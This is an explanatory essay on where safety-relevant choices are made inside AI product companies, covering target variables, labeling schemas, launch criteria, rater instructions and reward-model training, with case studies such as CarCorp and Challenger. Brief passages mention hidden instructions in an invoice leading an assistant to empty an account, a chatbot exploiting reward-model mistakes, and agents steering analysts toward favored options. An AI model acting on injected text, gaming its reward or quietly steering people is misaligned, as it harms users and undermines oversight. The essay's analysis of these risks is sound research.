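# Where safety-relevant decisions are made inside AI product organizations

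## How an AI product reaches its users, and who can decide what on the way

An AI product is software that relies on a model, a program that has learned from data how to produce output such as a forecast, a picture or a reply to a question. Chatbots are the most familiar kind. Many of the companies that sell AI products have published ethical principles, hired people to look for harms and set up reviews of products before release. But many choices that affect safety never go through a review. A safety-relevant decision is any choice that changes how likely an AI system is to cause harm or to act against its developers' stated intentions, whether or not anyone calls it a safety choice.

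Five groups make most of these decisions. Engineers, including data scientists and researchers, build and train the model. Product managers choose what a team works on and are responsible for getting it to customers. Responsible AI staff, some of whom work under titles such as AI ethics or trust and safety, have the job of finding and reducing harms, but usually have no authority over the product. Lawyers judge the legal risk. Executives set goals, budgets and dates, and can overrule everyone else.

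### One feature, from idea to release

In an invented example, a company with a popular chatbot wants to add a money helper that lets users connect a bank account, ask about their spending and, if they wish, have the assistant pay a bill. Real companies take the steps in different orders, and often several at once.

The product manager starts by writing down whom the feature is for and which number should rise if it succeeds, such as the share of users who come back within a week. If the engineers then build a model to forecast who will come back, that share becomes its target variable, the measurable quantity a model learns to predict as a stand-in for what the organization wants to know. The manager could have picked missed bills instead. A helper tuned to bring people back and one tuned to prevent missed bills will treat an anxious user who checks the balance thirty times a day very differently,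 but probably nobody at the planning meeting sees the choice as a safety decision.

The engineers next gather old conversations and write a guide for the workers who will label them. The guide has four labels for a payment request: bill, transfer, subscription and other. Conversations in which a fraudster is coaching the customer over the phone have no label of their own, so they all go into "other". As a result, the model can't learn from the labels to distinguish them from a gift to a nephew, and nobody can later look up how many there were.

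Engineers and researchers then train how the model answers, using a reward signal, a score that makes some responses more likely and others less. The scores are often based on the judgments of people who read two answers and mark the better one, following written instructions. If the instructions put friendliness first, an answer encouraging a holiday the user can't afford can score higher than one mentioning the rent.

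The engineers and the product manager also write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's words. They choose the assistant's tool permissions, which determine what it may do in other software, such as whether it can send a payment by itself or only after the user presses a button. Without the button, hidden instructions in an invoice could cause the assistant to empty an account. A lawyer may well ask about payment permissions, since they involve other people's money, but is unlikely to read every line of the prompt. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that developers usually have their greatest influence over ethics when they turn a task into working software, because any ethical question still open at that point falls to them.

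Engineers and responsible AI staff then test the result. They might stage 500 fraud attempts and count how many the assistant pays. A launch criterion is a condition that a product is meant to meet before release. It is blocking if failure stops the release, and tracking if the team only records the outcome. This distinction was central to OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. The product manager or an executive usually decides whether the fraud test is blocking and what score counts as a pass.

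If the tests go well enough, the product manager and the data scientists run an A/B test, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the team compares their behavior. They decide what to measure and for how long. A two-week test will show whether people come back, but not whether they slide into debt. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) found that responsible AI staff at some companies had built measures of fairness or toxicity into the software that runs these trials, so that engineers saw them beside the business figures. The product team still decided what to do about a bad figure.

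An outsider would expect safety to come up at the launch meeting. In the more established programs that Ahlawat and colleagues heard about, a product passed several checkpoints with named reviewers, especially if legal and policy teams had flagged it as high-risk. Reviewers insisted on essential changes before release and gave lower priority to changes that would take longer. So at the money helper's launch meeting, the choice may be whether a fraud warning ships with the first version or the second. The warning is a mitigation, which is a change meant to reduce a known risk rather than measure it.

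The product keeps changing after release. An engineer swaps in a newer model, rewrites a sentence of the prompt or raises the payment limit. Each time, someone has to judge whether the change is big enough to go back through review, and that person is often on the team that wants the change. If they class a new model as maintenance, the reviewers may never see it.

In this account, product managers are involved at nearly every step, and earlier research treated them as gatekeepers. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management roles. The interviewees tended to describe themselves instead as guardrails: they upheld standards set above them and saw ethical questions as senior management's to answer. One, at a company with many teams and much bureaucracy before launch, trusted that colleagues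 had already approved the tool. Smith and colleagues ask who ends up deciding if engineers think product managers decide and product managers think their bosses do. Interviews can't fully answer this, because people who lack power and people who would rather not take responsibility for a decision describe their roles in much the same way.

### Four ways to settle a matter

The company can use formal review to settle whether the money helper will pay a fraudster. A formal review is a scheduled examination by people with the authority to approve, change or stop a release. For example, reviewers who object to the feature might require a confirmation button. The review has a date and a list of attendees, and may also have a written reason for the decision.

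A schema choice, which is a decision about which categories, fields, labels or permitted actions a system can represent, can also settle the question months earlier. It limits everything that people later build on the system. The labeling guide with no label for coached customers is one example. Another would be a payment tool with the actions "send" and "cancel" but no "hold for a day". If a reviewer later asks for suspicious payments to wait, the team will have to rebuild the tool to make that possible.

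Whoever writes a launch criterion into the plan and makes the test blocking decides in advance which results will stop a release, with no discussion at the end. If an assistant must refuse 95 percent of staged frauds and refuses only 91 percent, the release stops. With a threshold of 90 percent, the same assistant would have passed and been released.

Finally, a deadline can keep a safety feature out of a launch without anyone rejecting it. If the fraud warning needs three more weeks and the launch is in two, the product ships without it. Employees can also have a personal stake in meeting the deadline. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", and responsible AI staff describe similar time pressure.

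In practice these four overlap. Reviewers can impose a launch criterion, a deadline can limit how much reviewers read, and an executive can override any of them. It still helps to distinguish them because they leave different records. A review leaves minutes, a schema choice leaves a file that nobody thinks of as a decision, and a missed deadline may leave only an item on a list for the next version.

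### Ideas from the study of organizations

Sociologists use the term decoupling for official policies that exist on paper but do not govern what people do. The classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), argues that organizations adopt many departments, programs and procedures because society expects a proper organization to have them. Having them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. But the procedures often get in the way of efficient work, and strict inspection would document the mismatch, so the organization keeps them but stops enforcing them strictly. Goals become vague, inspections become ceremonial, data on results become hard to find, and staff solve practical problems among themselves while everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan were thinking of schools and hospitals, whose results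 are hard to judge, and AI safety is arguably harder to judge than either. But their argument is about organizations in general, and it doesn't establish whether a given review board is ceremonial. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, people whose company had a policy on generative AI had much higher odds of reporting adversarial testing, in which staff attack their own system to find its weaknesses (an odds ratio of about 14). The same people reported both the policy and the testing, so this doesn't show that one caused the other, but we wouldn't expect such an association if the policies were purely ceremonial.

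Discretion is the room a person has to decide when the rules are silent, vague or in conflict. The political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, studied it among teachers, police officers and welfare workers. They have too many cases and too little time to treat each person individually, as they were trained to, so they invent routines for handling people by type. Lipsky claims that these decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out", whatever the legislature intended. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on the same theory when they discuss AI companies. The engineer with the labeling guide seems to be in a similar position, but a teacher sees the pupil, whereas the engineer will probably never meet the customer whom the fraudster is coaching, and so gets less warning that a routine has gone wrong. According to *Street Level Bureaucracy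 and the Corrupted World of Management*, Lipsky also pays too little attention to managers, who have considerable discretion themselves and shape how much their subordinates have. That criticism seems right for companies in which an executive can set the launch date alone.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is the case that most complicates any simple contrast between formal review and ordinary work. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber seals in the booster rockets, called O-rings, had failed in the cold. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, in Columbia Magazine, recounts that the sociologist Diane Vaughan went to the archives expecting to find managers who broke the rules, but found that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision procedure. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that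 when hot gas damaged the seals on some flights, the engineers made a repair, the next shuttle returned with little or no damage, and they concluded that they understood the problem. After enough repetitions, they considered some damage normal. Each time, their assessment went through a four-level Flight Readiness Review, which was formal, adversarial and open to all. The senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, so they repeatedly approved the risk.

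Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, calls this the normalization of deviance. The agency accepted one anomaly, then more and more, until flying with damaged seals was routine. On the eve of the launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, but their managers weighed that warning against years of approved flights and overruled them. NASA always grounded the shuttle for dangers that everyone could recognize, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its review let through ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. Safety staff heard of a problem only if the engineers had already classed it as serious. After the accident, a presidential commission called for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority, and NASA set up the office without the authority. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after years of accepting strikes by loose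 foam in much the same way. A decision can therefore pass through every formal stage and still be made, in effect, by the people who prepared the paperwork.

### What the evidence can show

Researchers learn about such decisions in several ways, and each misses something. In fieldwork, a researcher sits with a team for weeks or months. This is the best way to catch a schema choice, since the people who make one rarely think it worth mentioning afterward. But few companies allow fieldwork, and a researcher may see only one or two teams. Interviews can cover many companies and show how people understand their own position, but they rely on memory and on what the speaker is willing to admit. Smith and colleagues list among their limitations that they never observed anyone at work.

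A company's own post-mortem can give dates, test results and internal objections that no outsider has, but the company chooses what goes in. Even an independent inquiry can misplace the cause. Vaughan found that the *Challenger* commission mainly blamed middle managers and left out the budget decisions in Washington that had pressed NASA to economize, and NASA's reforms then followed the commission's diagnosis. Court exhibits are valuable because people mostly wrote them at the time, for colleagues rather than the public. But lawyers choose the ones that help their case, and a single email seldom shows what was said in the meeting after it. Journalists can get people to talk who would never take part in an academic study, but their sources are often anonymous and may have a grievance, and readers cannot check what a source left out.

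Failures become public far more often than successes. If the money helper empties an account, there may be a lawsuit, an apology and a newspaper story. Nobody outside the company hears about the engineer who adds a confirmation button, and few hear about the reviewer who gets a bad feature dropped early. Any collection of known cases will therefore make both ordinary product work and formal review look worse than they are, and it is hard to say which is misrepresented more.

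The other bias is in who was interviewed. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, also interviewed 26 people with roles in responsible AI projects. Ten of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants were product or project managers, but they managed ethics work. Many participants admitted that they had little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions. Much of the literature on being overruled therefore comes from people who were not present when it happened. The interviews by Smith and colleagues help to correct this, but a large technology company sent out the call for interviewees, and Google funded the research. Fewer than half of the survey's respondents gave product manager as their role, and respondents could qualify just by using generative AI in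 their own daily work, so many may never have shipped an AI product.

None of these studies measures the share of a product's safety-relevant decisions that people make outside formal review. The nearest figures concern people's experience. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software practitioners, 30 of the 121 who answered a question about intervening when ethical issues arose said that they could rarely or never do so. Asked how often such concerns had influenced the final product, 24 of 116 answered "rarely" and 7 "never". In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 25.4 percent of respondents reported auditing generative AI tools, 14.2 percent reported adversarial testing, and 19.8 percent had taken none of the responsible AI measures on the list. These shares of respondents can't be converted into shares of decisions, because a manager who has never run an audit may work in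 the same organization as a team that runs them every week.

An actual count of safety-relevant decisions would also need a list of all the candidates, including choices nobody recognized as safety-relevant, and a rule for whether a labeling guide with forty entries is one decision or forty. This would be difficult, but a researcher with access to a company's change log could draw a random sample of changes, judge which ones affected safety, and trace who approved each of those and whether a reviewer saw it.

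## A data science team chooses what its model will predict

The most detailed published account of a company choosing a target variable is *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), which is about car loans for people with poor credit. One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews there. The paper uses pseudonyms throughout and calls the company DataVector.

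CarCorp, one of DataVector's subsidiaries, collected details online from people who wanted to buy a car but had low credit scores (about 300 to 600) or little credit history. It sold these details, called leads, to car dealers, who then contacted the borrowers. CarCorp's project manager, Brian, wanted to use data science to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

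### From a good lead to a credit score above 500

CarCorp's business staff first had to agree on what a good lead was. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and according to Ron, a business analyst, they narrowed this down to how likely the person was to get financing for a car at the dealer who received the lead. Dealers had different approval rules, so the first target variable was the individual dealer's decision. With a model that predicted this decision, CarCorp could send each borrower to the dealer most likely to approve them.

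CarCorp had handled nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, and they had little incentive to. The data scientists looked at the records and said there were too few. They advised the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something else they could predict with the data they already had, although nobody had argued that the dealer's decision was a bad target.

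The next candidate was the borrower's credit score. Two people of the same age, with the same income and housing costs, could have very different scores, and a dealer might finance only one of them. US law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without the borrower's consent, but affiliates and lending agencies supplied approximate score ranges for about a tenth of its leads. These ranges had already improved CarCorp's forecasts of who could get financing, so the business team asked whether machine learning could estimate the ranges for the rest.

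Suppliers reported scores in different ranges. One might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500, and a model can't learn from categories that overlap. While a data scientist, Alex, was trying to reconcile the ranges, the business analysts found a simpler target. Market analysis and some word of mouth indicated that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the model would predict only whether a person's score was above 500. This replaced the teams' original question about a particular borrower and dealer with one cutoff for everybody.

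This didn't work either. Too many people were between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cutoff, and Alex's best models did only slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by zip code didn't help. In mid-June Alex discussed buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, with Marcus, who managed data science projects, and Cliff, the director of data science. Alex said they would have to buy the data to find out whether it was useful. Cliff told them to read the description online and work it out. They decided not to buy it, and the project stopped two months later.

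Everyone in these discussions was a manager, a business analyst or a data scientist. The account includes no lawyer, ethics specialist or borrower, and the business team spoke for the dealers. Passi and Barocas write that the staff "did not explicitly debate the ethical implications" of what they were building. But the two targets would have treated borrowers quite differently. If CarCorp had matched people with dealers, nearly every borrower would have had a chance of reaching one, though the model would also have learned whatever prejudices the dealers had shown. With the cutoff, a borrower with a score of 480 might never have reached any dealer, even if dealers had financed such people before. But the cutoff might also have led dealers to consider people above 500 whom they would normally have passed over. Passi and Barocas don't say which target was fairer, and I think they are right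 that it depends on whether one cares more about access to credit or about dealers' bias.

Passi and Barocas describe no formal review, and poor accuracy ended the project. If Alex's model had been accurate, any reviewer who saw it before launch would have received a working product with the cutoff already built in. CarCorp never launched the model, so the case shows how a team settles on a target but provides no evidence of harm to borrowers. Passi and Barocas chose this project because its changes of target were especially visible, although they observed similar dynamics in several others.

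### Why a later fairness test can't undo the choice

Suppose a clinic has two places in a home-visit program and wants to give them to the patients who need them most. Its data scientists have years of records on medical spending, so they could predict what each patient will spend next year. They could instead predict how many days each patient will be seriously ill, but they would have to collect new data. Suppose also that either model would predict its target perfectly.

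| Patient | Lives | Spending next year | Days seriously ill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Near the clinic | $12,000 | 20 |
| Ben | Near the clinic | $9,000 | 10 |
| Chloe | Two hours away | $7,000 | 45 |
| Dev | Two hours away | $5,000 | 30 |
| Ewa | Two hours away | $3,000 | 60 |

Ana and Ben get the places if the model predicts spending, but Ewa and Chloe get them if it predicts illness. The patients who live far away see a doctor less often, so they cost less even when they are sicker.

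Suppose the clinic chooses spending and someone tests the model for fairness by comparing its errors for near and distant patients. The model makes no errors in either group, so it passes. A different test, which counts the places each group receives, would show that the distant patients got none. But if the clinic then reserved one place for a distant patient, the model would give it to Chloe, and Ewa, the sickest of the five, would still be last. Nothing in the spending data shows that Ewa is ill. To find out, the clinic would have to collect the data it decided not to collect at the start. It would then have to change the target.

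*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a widely used American healthcare algorithm predicted spending as a stand-in for health needs. Its cost predictions appeared equally reliable for Black and White patients, but among patients with the same risk score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. Researchers could see this only because they compared the scores with a measure of health.

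Passi and Barocas explain that ordinary testing tends to miss such problems because the test data are usually labeled in the same way as the training data. If police arrest people more readily in some neighborhoods than in others, a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime will reproduce the pattern, and its predictions will look correct when tested against other arrest records. Even an accurately measured target can be unfair, because it is distributed unevenly between groups or the available data predict it better for some groups than for others.

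### What data scientists do when a target fails

The CarCorp case covers one failed project at one company. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from late 2023 with fifteen other data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they construct targets. Each described a past project and then worked through a hypothetical one. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, and six of the fifteen worked only in academia, so the sample isn't representative of product teams.

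"Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with whatever is at hand. The interviewees typically started from the data they had, tried a target, looked at the results and tried again. They judged a target by five criteria:

- **Validity:** does it measure what the team actually cares about?
- **Simplicity:** can the team explain and maintain it?
- **Predictability:** can a model forecast it accurately enough?
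- **Portability:** will it work in another hospital or school district?
- **Resource requirements:** what will it cost in money, time and staff?

When a target failed on one of these, data scientists often swapped it for another. One researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes started with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney disease because it was more closely related to the blood measurements in the dataset. But those measurements were so close to the definition of kidney disease that the model may not have been forecasting much. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, and would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

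Others combined several measures into one target. A data scientist who wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of new college students used test scores to predict their grades, and treated students whose grades were lower than predicted as having a poor work ethic. The data scientist's later observations supported this measure, since these students were more willing to copy homework and the predictions closely tracked who stayed on and graduated. But a student who works nights to support a family could also get lower grades than predicted, and the measure would count that as a lack of effort.

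Combined targets can also be hard to defend to colleagues. Another interviewee built a measure of student "engagement" from several outcomes, but software engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features. The interviewee found it easier to justify a single outcome they regarded as "hard data", though they acknowledged that the combined measure had advantages in validity. In this case, the people whose features the model was evaluating influenced how it measured success.

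Guerdan and colleagues found that people were often strict about a model's accuracy but flexible about validity, meaning whether the target was the right one. One interviewee would proceed only if a model scored at least 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nobody had an equivalent number for validity, perhaps because it can't be reduced to a single figure. In several projects, people lowered their standards of validity during the work to get a simpler or more accurate model.

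One of the fifteen data scientists abandoned a project because the model's target wasn't valid. The model was meant to find patients in a general clinic who were at risk of celiac disease, and it predicted test results well. But doctors had ordered the tests only for patients who already looked ill, so the model's accuracy on them was little evidence of how it would perform on everyone else who came in. The project had support and momentum, and the flaw didn't show up in the accuracy figures. The data scientist noticed it partly because of a personal interest in biostatistics, and stopped the project after the team failed to find a workaround. Ordinary product work can therefore catch a bad target, but in this case it depended on one person's knowledge of biostatistics.

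*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment on how accuracy influences the choice of target. The 48 participants came from science and engineering fields, and all had some training in machine learning. They chose from 55 candidate targets for a model of how COVID-19 had affected students' grades or mental health, and software trained and tested a model for each candidate almost immediately. Participants who got no recommendations started with relevant targets and gradually drifted toward ones that were easier to predict. Those who saw the most accurately predicted targets first also ended up with less relevant ones. When the software displayed an estimate of relevance as well, people chose more relevant targets and gave up some accuracy.

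The software's relevance score was also the researchers' main measure of relevance, which could make the result partly circular, but they found the same pattern with the participants' own judgments. The participants had no customers or deadlines, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be at a company, but it suggests that a fairly easy change to the tools would help.

### Who decides what gets built

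Someone has usually decided that the product should exist before the team debates what its model will predict. At CarCorp, the data scientists could question whether the records were good enough, but the business side had set the aim of keeping dealers as customers.

*Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) studied this earlier choice with fifteen professionals, including designers, data scientists, engineers and product managers. In four teams, the participants played employees of an invented education company and rated six ideas for AI products. All four teams rated two of the ideas high in risk and low in benefit: a system that would grade teachers, partly from classroom video, and one that would watch students' faces for signs of cheating. The recruitment materials hadn't mentioned ethics, although the rating sheets included questions about harm and bias.

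In the group interviews afterward, most participants said that they had no part in choosing which new products their employers made, though they helped to choose small improvements to existing ones. The few who did help to select products, such as product managers, used structured scoring methods, but said that board members or investors often overrode their "final" decisions in favor of ambitious, risky ideas that followed market trends. They also said that senior executives tended to dismiss doubts about feasibility because they believed enough effort would solve any technical problem. People from large companies described product decisions made by senior leaders, while at startups the main question was often whether the team could build a first version within days.

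Jung and colleagues didn't interview the boards or investors, who might describe the same decisions differently, and they don't say how many overrides there were. But if these accounts are typical, many people who could recognize a bad idea at the start aren't asked about it until they have to build it.

### When the product is built on a language model

Most of this evidence concerns models that a team trains for one purpose. A team that builds a chatbot today usually rents a general language model from another company. That company trained it with label categories and reward signals that the product team didn't choose and usually can't change. The product team therefore has no target variable in CarCorp's sense, but it still has to decide what counts as a good answer, which resembles choosing a target variable.

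Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on such products (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). One described a meeting to decide what the team would measure, where the designers, product managers and engineers turned out to be talking about different things. They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether an answer is supported by the documents the customer provided. Product managers found it the easiest measure to understand, and it was the one that people "were rejecting the least". Colleagues had considered relevance too hard to measure, much as CarCorp had found dealers' decisions too hard to obtain. An answer can be fully grounded and still be useless or harmful, for example if it accurately quotes an outdated policy.

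CarCorp had some recorded credit scores to test against, whereas a chatbot team often has to invent its test questions and decide what counts as a correct answer, and reasonable users may disagree. CarCorp's cutoff would also have directly determined which borrowers reached a dealer, while a groundedness score changes nothing until someone acts on it. The same interviewee asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, and whether it would withdraw the product if scores were bad, and got no answer. As a launch criterion, the score was tracking rather than blocking. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning test results into improvements, often because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model itself was at fault.

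Companies, hospitals and public agencies still build predictive models, and language models now write some of the code. Zhang and Coston tested whether language models choose the right outcome to predict. In one of their tasks, a child-welfare hotline must decide which reports to investigate, so it needs to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody steps in. The historical records include families who were investigated and received help. A model trained on all of these records will rate families who responded well to help as low-risk, and may then recommend ignoring reports about similar families. Under certain assumptions, the team can fix this by training only on cases that the hotline didn't investigate.

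Zhang and Coston gave tasks of this kind to eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When the prompt included only a general description of the task and the data, the six older models never wrote suitable code for child welfare or healthcare. The five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 23 percent of child-welfare responses and 2 percent of healthcare ones. In another 57 percent of child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem but didn't fix it in the code, though most of these responses included an explicit warning. When the prompt explained in ordinary language how past decisions had affected the outcomes and how people would use the predictions, the newer models wrote suitable code at least 99 percent of the time.

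The data were mostly synthetic, and the researchers examined the code without running it, so these figures may not match results in a real agency. They also cover only one kind of mistake. In the healthcare task, even the correct code predicted cost as a stand-in for need, because the researchers had specified cost as the outcome. But adding a few sentences of context had a large effect, which suggests that the newer models can often do the right analysis, and that much depends on whether the person asking knows the setting well enough to describe it.

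That person may also defer to the model. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment at Anthropic by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, who randomly assigned AI agents instructions to favor particular options and had expert analysts work with them. When choosing which outcome to measure, 92 percent of the analysts selected the one their agent favored. If analysts behave this way at work, whoever writes an agent's instructions could choose the target for many projects without being involved in them.

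## Rating instructions and scoring rules that shape a model's behavior

A language model that a product team rents has already been shaped by many judgments about what a good answer looks like. People following instructions made many of these judgments, and engineers turned them into scores for training.

### From the client's email to the label

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) is one of the most detailed studies of how such instructions reach the people who follow them, though it covers image labeling rather than chatbots. It draws on several weeks of fieldwork in mid-2019 at two companies that label images for clients. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mainly young and from very poor neighborhoods, and paid annotators the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia used about 60 refugees and migrants from the Middle East as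 freelancers and paid them by the picture.

In one Sofia project, a client that wanted to train a facial recognition model for mobile phones emailed very short instructions. Annotators had to draw a box around each face and label the person's sex as male or female, their age group, and their ethnicity as Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". This choice of schema left out people from the Middle East, where nearly all the company's workers came from, so annotators would have had to put a person from their own region into one of the seven categories. Yet the annotators told the researchers that the labels were obvious, and Ali, who managed the project, said nobody had asked about the list.

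A project to label photos of damaged cars shows the usual steps in more detail. A Spanish client supplied the photos, a PDF of instructions with examples, and the labeling software, which had a fixed menu of car parts. Eva, who founded the Sofia company, explained the task in English, and Ali translated it into Arabic for those who needed it. The annotators practiced in the office while Ali walked around answering questions. Once they were working from home, Ali reviewed their pictures every day and called them back in if their labels were inconsistent. Eva made the final check. Ali didn't know what the labels were for, and Eva had only a rough idea that an insurance or car rental app would use them. The annotators therefore had no way of knowing that someone's payout might depend on how severe they rated a dent.

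An annotator who thinks a category is wrong can ask about it. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, described taking such questions to the team leader, who passes them to a quality analyst, who passes them to the client for a final decision. Elisabeth recalled being entirely sure of an interpretation until the client rejected it, and concluded, "I had been wrong all along." Eva said of clients that "we usually obey everything that they say". So annotators who object to a category tend to end up asking what the client meant by it.

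Staff at both companies defined quality as doing what the client expects. Their quality control had several layers and was quite strict, but it checked the labels against the instructions and never examined the instructions themselves. When one prospective client let the Buenos Aires team invent its own categories for vehicles at a gas station, the team still tried to guess what the client would value most, the quality analyst said.

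Some people did have doubts. Eva considered the face project one of the company's most controversial, but believed clients wouldn't spend time or money on questions of bias. An intern assessing the company's social impact suspected that clients preferred a contractor "that doesn't ask too many questions". These are contractors' guesses about their clients. Miceli and colleagues interviewed staff at one company in Berlin that buys labeled images, but it wasn't a client of either firm, so the study doesn't show how anyone chose those seven ethnicities. The researchers also deliberately chose companies with clear hierarchies, and several of the Sofia annotators spoke limited English, which may have made them sound more accepting than they were.

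### How choices between two answers train a chatbot

People who rate chatbot answers usually just pick the better of two replies, often without recording a reason. In the money helper's holiday example, reply A is the warm one that suggests a beach, and reply B is the one that mentions the rent.

Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a numerical score. They usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

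P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If nine out of ten raters choose the beach, training pushes A's score toward about 2.2 above B's, the gap at which the formula gives 0.9. The reward model can then score replies that no person has seen, including replies about pensions or medicines, based on a comparatively small number of human choices.

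The final step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes replies to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. To keep it from drifting too far in pursuit of points, developers subtract a penalty for differing from an earlier version of the model. The chatbot therefore learns to maximize

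average score − λ × (distance from the earlier version)

where engineers choose λ. If they set it high, the chatbot hardly changes. If they set it low, the chatbot can get better at whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes.

Like CarCorp's credit model, the reward model has a target variable. It predicts which reply a rater would pick, as a stand-in for which reply is good. Developers can also reward other things, as OpenAI did with users' thumbs-up clicks in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

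### How much the raters decide

A rater who picks a reply about rent over another reply may value honesty, dislike the other reply's tone, or have had trouble with a landlord, but the data include only the choice. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) try to infer the principles behind such choices. They define alignment discretion as "the latitude afforded to annotators to operationalize alignment principles", where an annotator can be a person or a model. Lipsky found the same discretion among welfare workers, but one rater's habit can affect a model's replies in millions of conversations.

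Their method starts with a list of principles and asks of each one, separately, which of two replies it favors. They write +1 if the principle favors the first reply, −1 if it favors the second and 0 if it favors neither, and they record the rater's choice in the same way. Multiplying two of these numbers gives +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Every pair of replies then belongs to one of three cases:

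- **Consensus:** at least one principle has a preference and no two disagree, so the principles settle the matter.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles disagree, so the rater has to decide which matters more.
- **Indifference:** no principle has a preference, so the rater can choose for any reason or none.

One illustration compares the replies "See a doctor" and "Take an aspirin". The principle of being helpful favors the aspirin, and the principle of referring people to experts favors the doctor. In this hypothetical case, a third principle, avoiding harm, is neutral, and the rater chooses "See a doctor".

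| | "See a doctor" = +1, "Take an aspirin" = −1 |
| --- | --- |
| Be helpful | −1 |
| Refer to experts | +1 |
| Avoid harm | 0 |
| Rater's choice | +1 |

The first two rows multiply to −1, so this is a conflict. Multiplying the rater's choice by "refer to experts" gives +1, and multiplying it by "be helpful" gives −1, so the rater favored referring to experts here.

One round says little, so Buyl and colleagues count the wins over a whole dataset. The supremacy of one principle over another is the share of their conflicts in which the rater sides with the first:

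supremacy of c over d = P(rater agrees with c, given that c and d disagree)

If these two principles conflict in 40 pairs and the raters choose the doctor in 30, "refer to experts" has a supremacy of 0.75 and "be helpful" has a supremacy of 0.25. Buyl and colleagues then give each principle a single weight, like a chess player's rating, so that the difference between two weights predicts which principle wins. With only these two principles, the difference would be the natural logarithm of 0.75/0.25, or about 1.1. Another company could publish the same three principles but hire raters who thought a headache was no reason to see a doctor. The same 40 pairs could then produce a difference of −1.1, and that company's chatbot would learn to recommend aspirin.

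Two further measures compare annotators. Arbitrariness is the share of consensus cases in which the annotator goes against the principles:

arbitrariness = P(rater disagrees with the principles, given consensus)

Discrepancy is the share of principle pairs that two annotators' rankings put in opposite orders. Three principles make three pairs, so if the annotators disagree about one pair, the discrepancy is a third.

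Buyl and colleagues tested 21 principles on two public datasets of human choices between chatbot replies, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles came from an earlier project on writing chatbot rules with public input, and GPT-4o judged which reply each one favored. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of the pairs of replies, and in the rest they either agreed or were all indifferent. Buyl and colleagues describe both conflict and indifference as frequent and conclude that explicit principles aren't enough.

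Even when the principles agreed, the human raters went against them in 28.9 percent of cases in the Anthropic data and about 14 percent in the Peking data. The raters weren't disobeying instructions, since neither dataset came with a complete list of principles and the raters had never seen these 21. GPT-4o also judged which answer was correct, which explains why its own choices went against the consensus less than 1 percent of the time. Some of the "arbitrary" human choices may have been a person noticing something that GPT-4o missed. The figures are still a warning to a developer who publishes a list of principles and then trains on choices that people made without it.

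Developers also influence the raters through hiring and instructions. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that it largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful, in the hope that a variety of people would make up for the lack of detailed checking. When OpenAI selected raters for an early instruction-following model, one of its four criteria was agreement with its own researchers, so it partly chose people who already shared its standard. Both decisions are relevant to safety, though they probably looked like questions of staffing and budget at the time.

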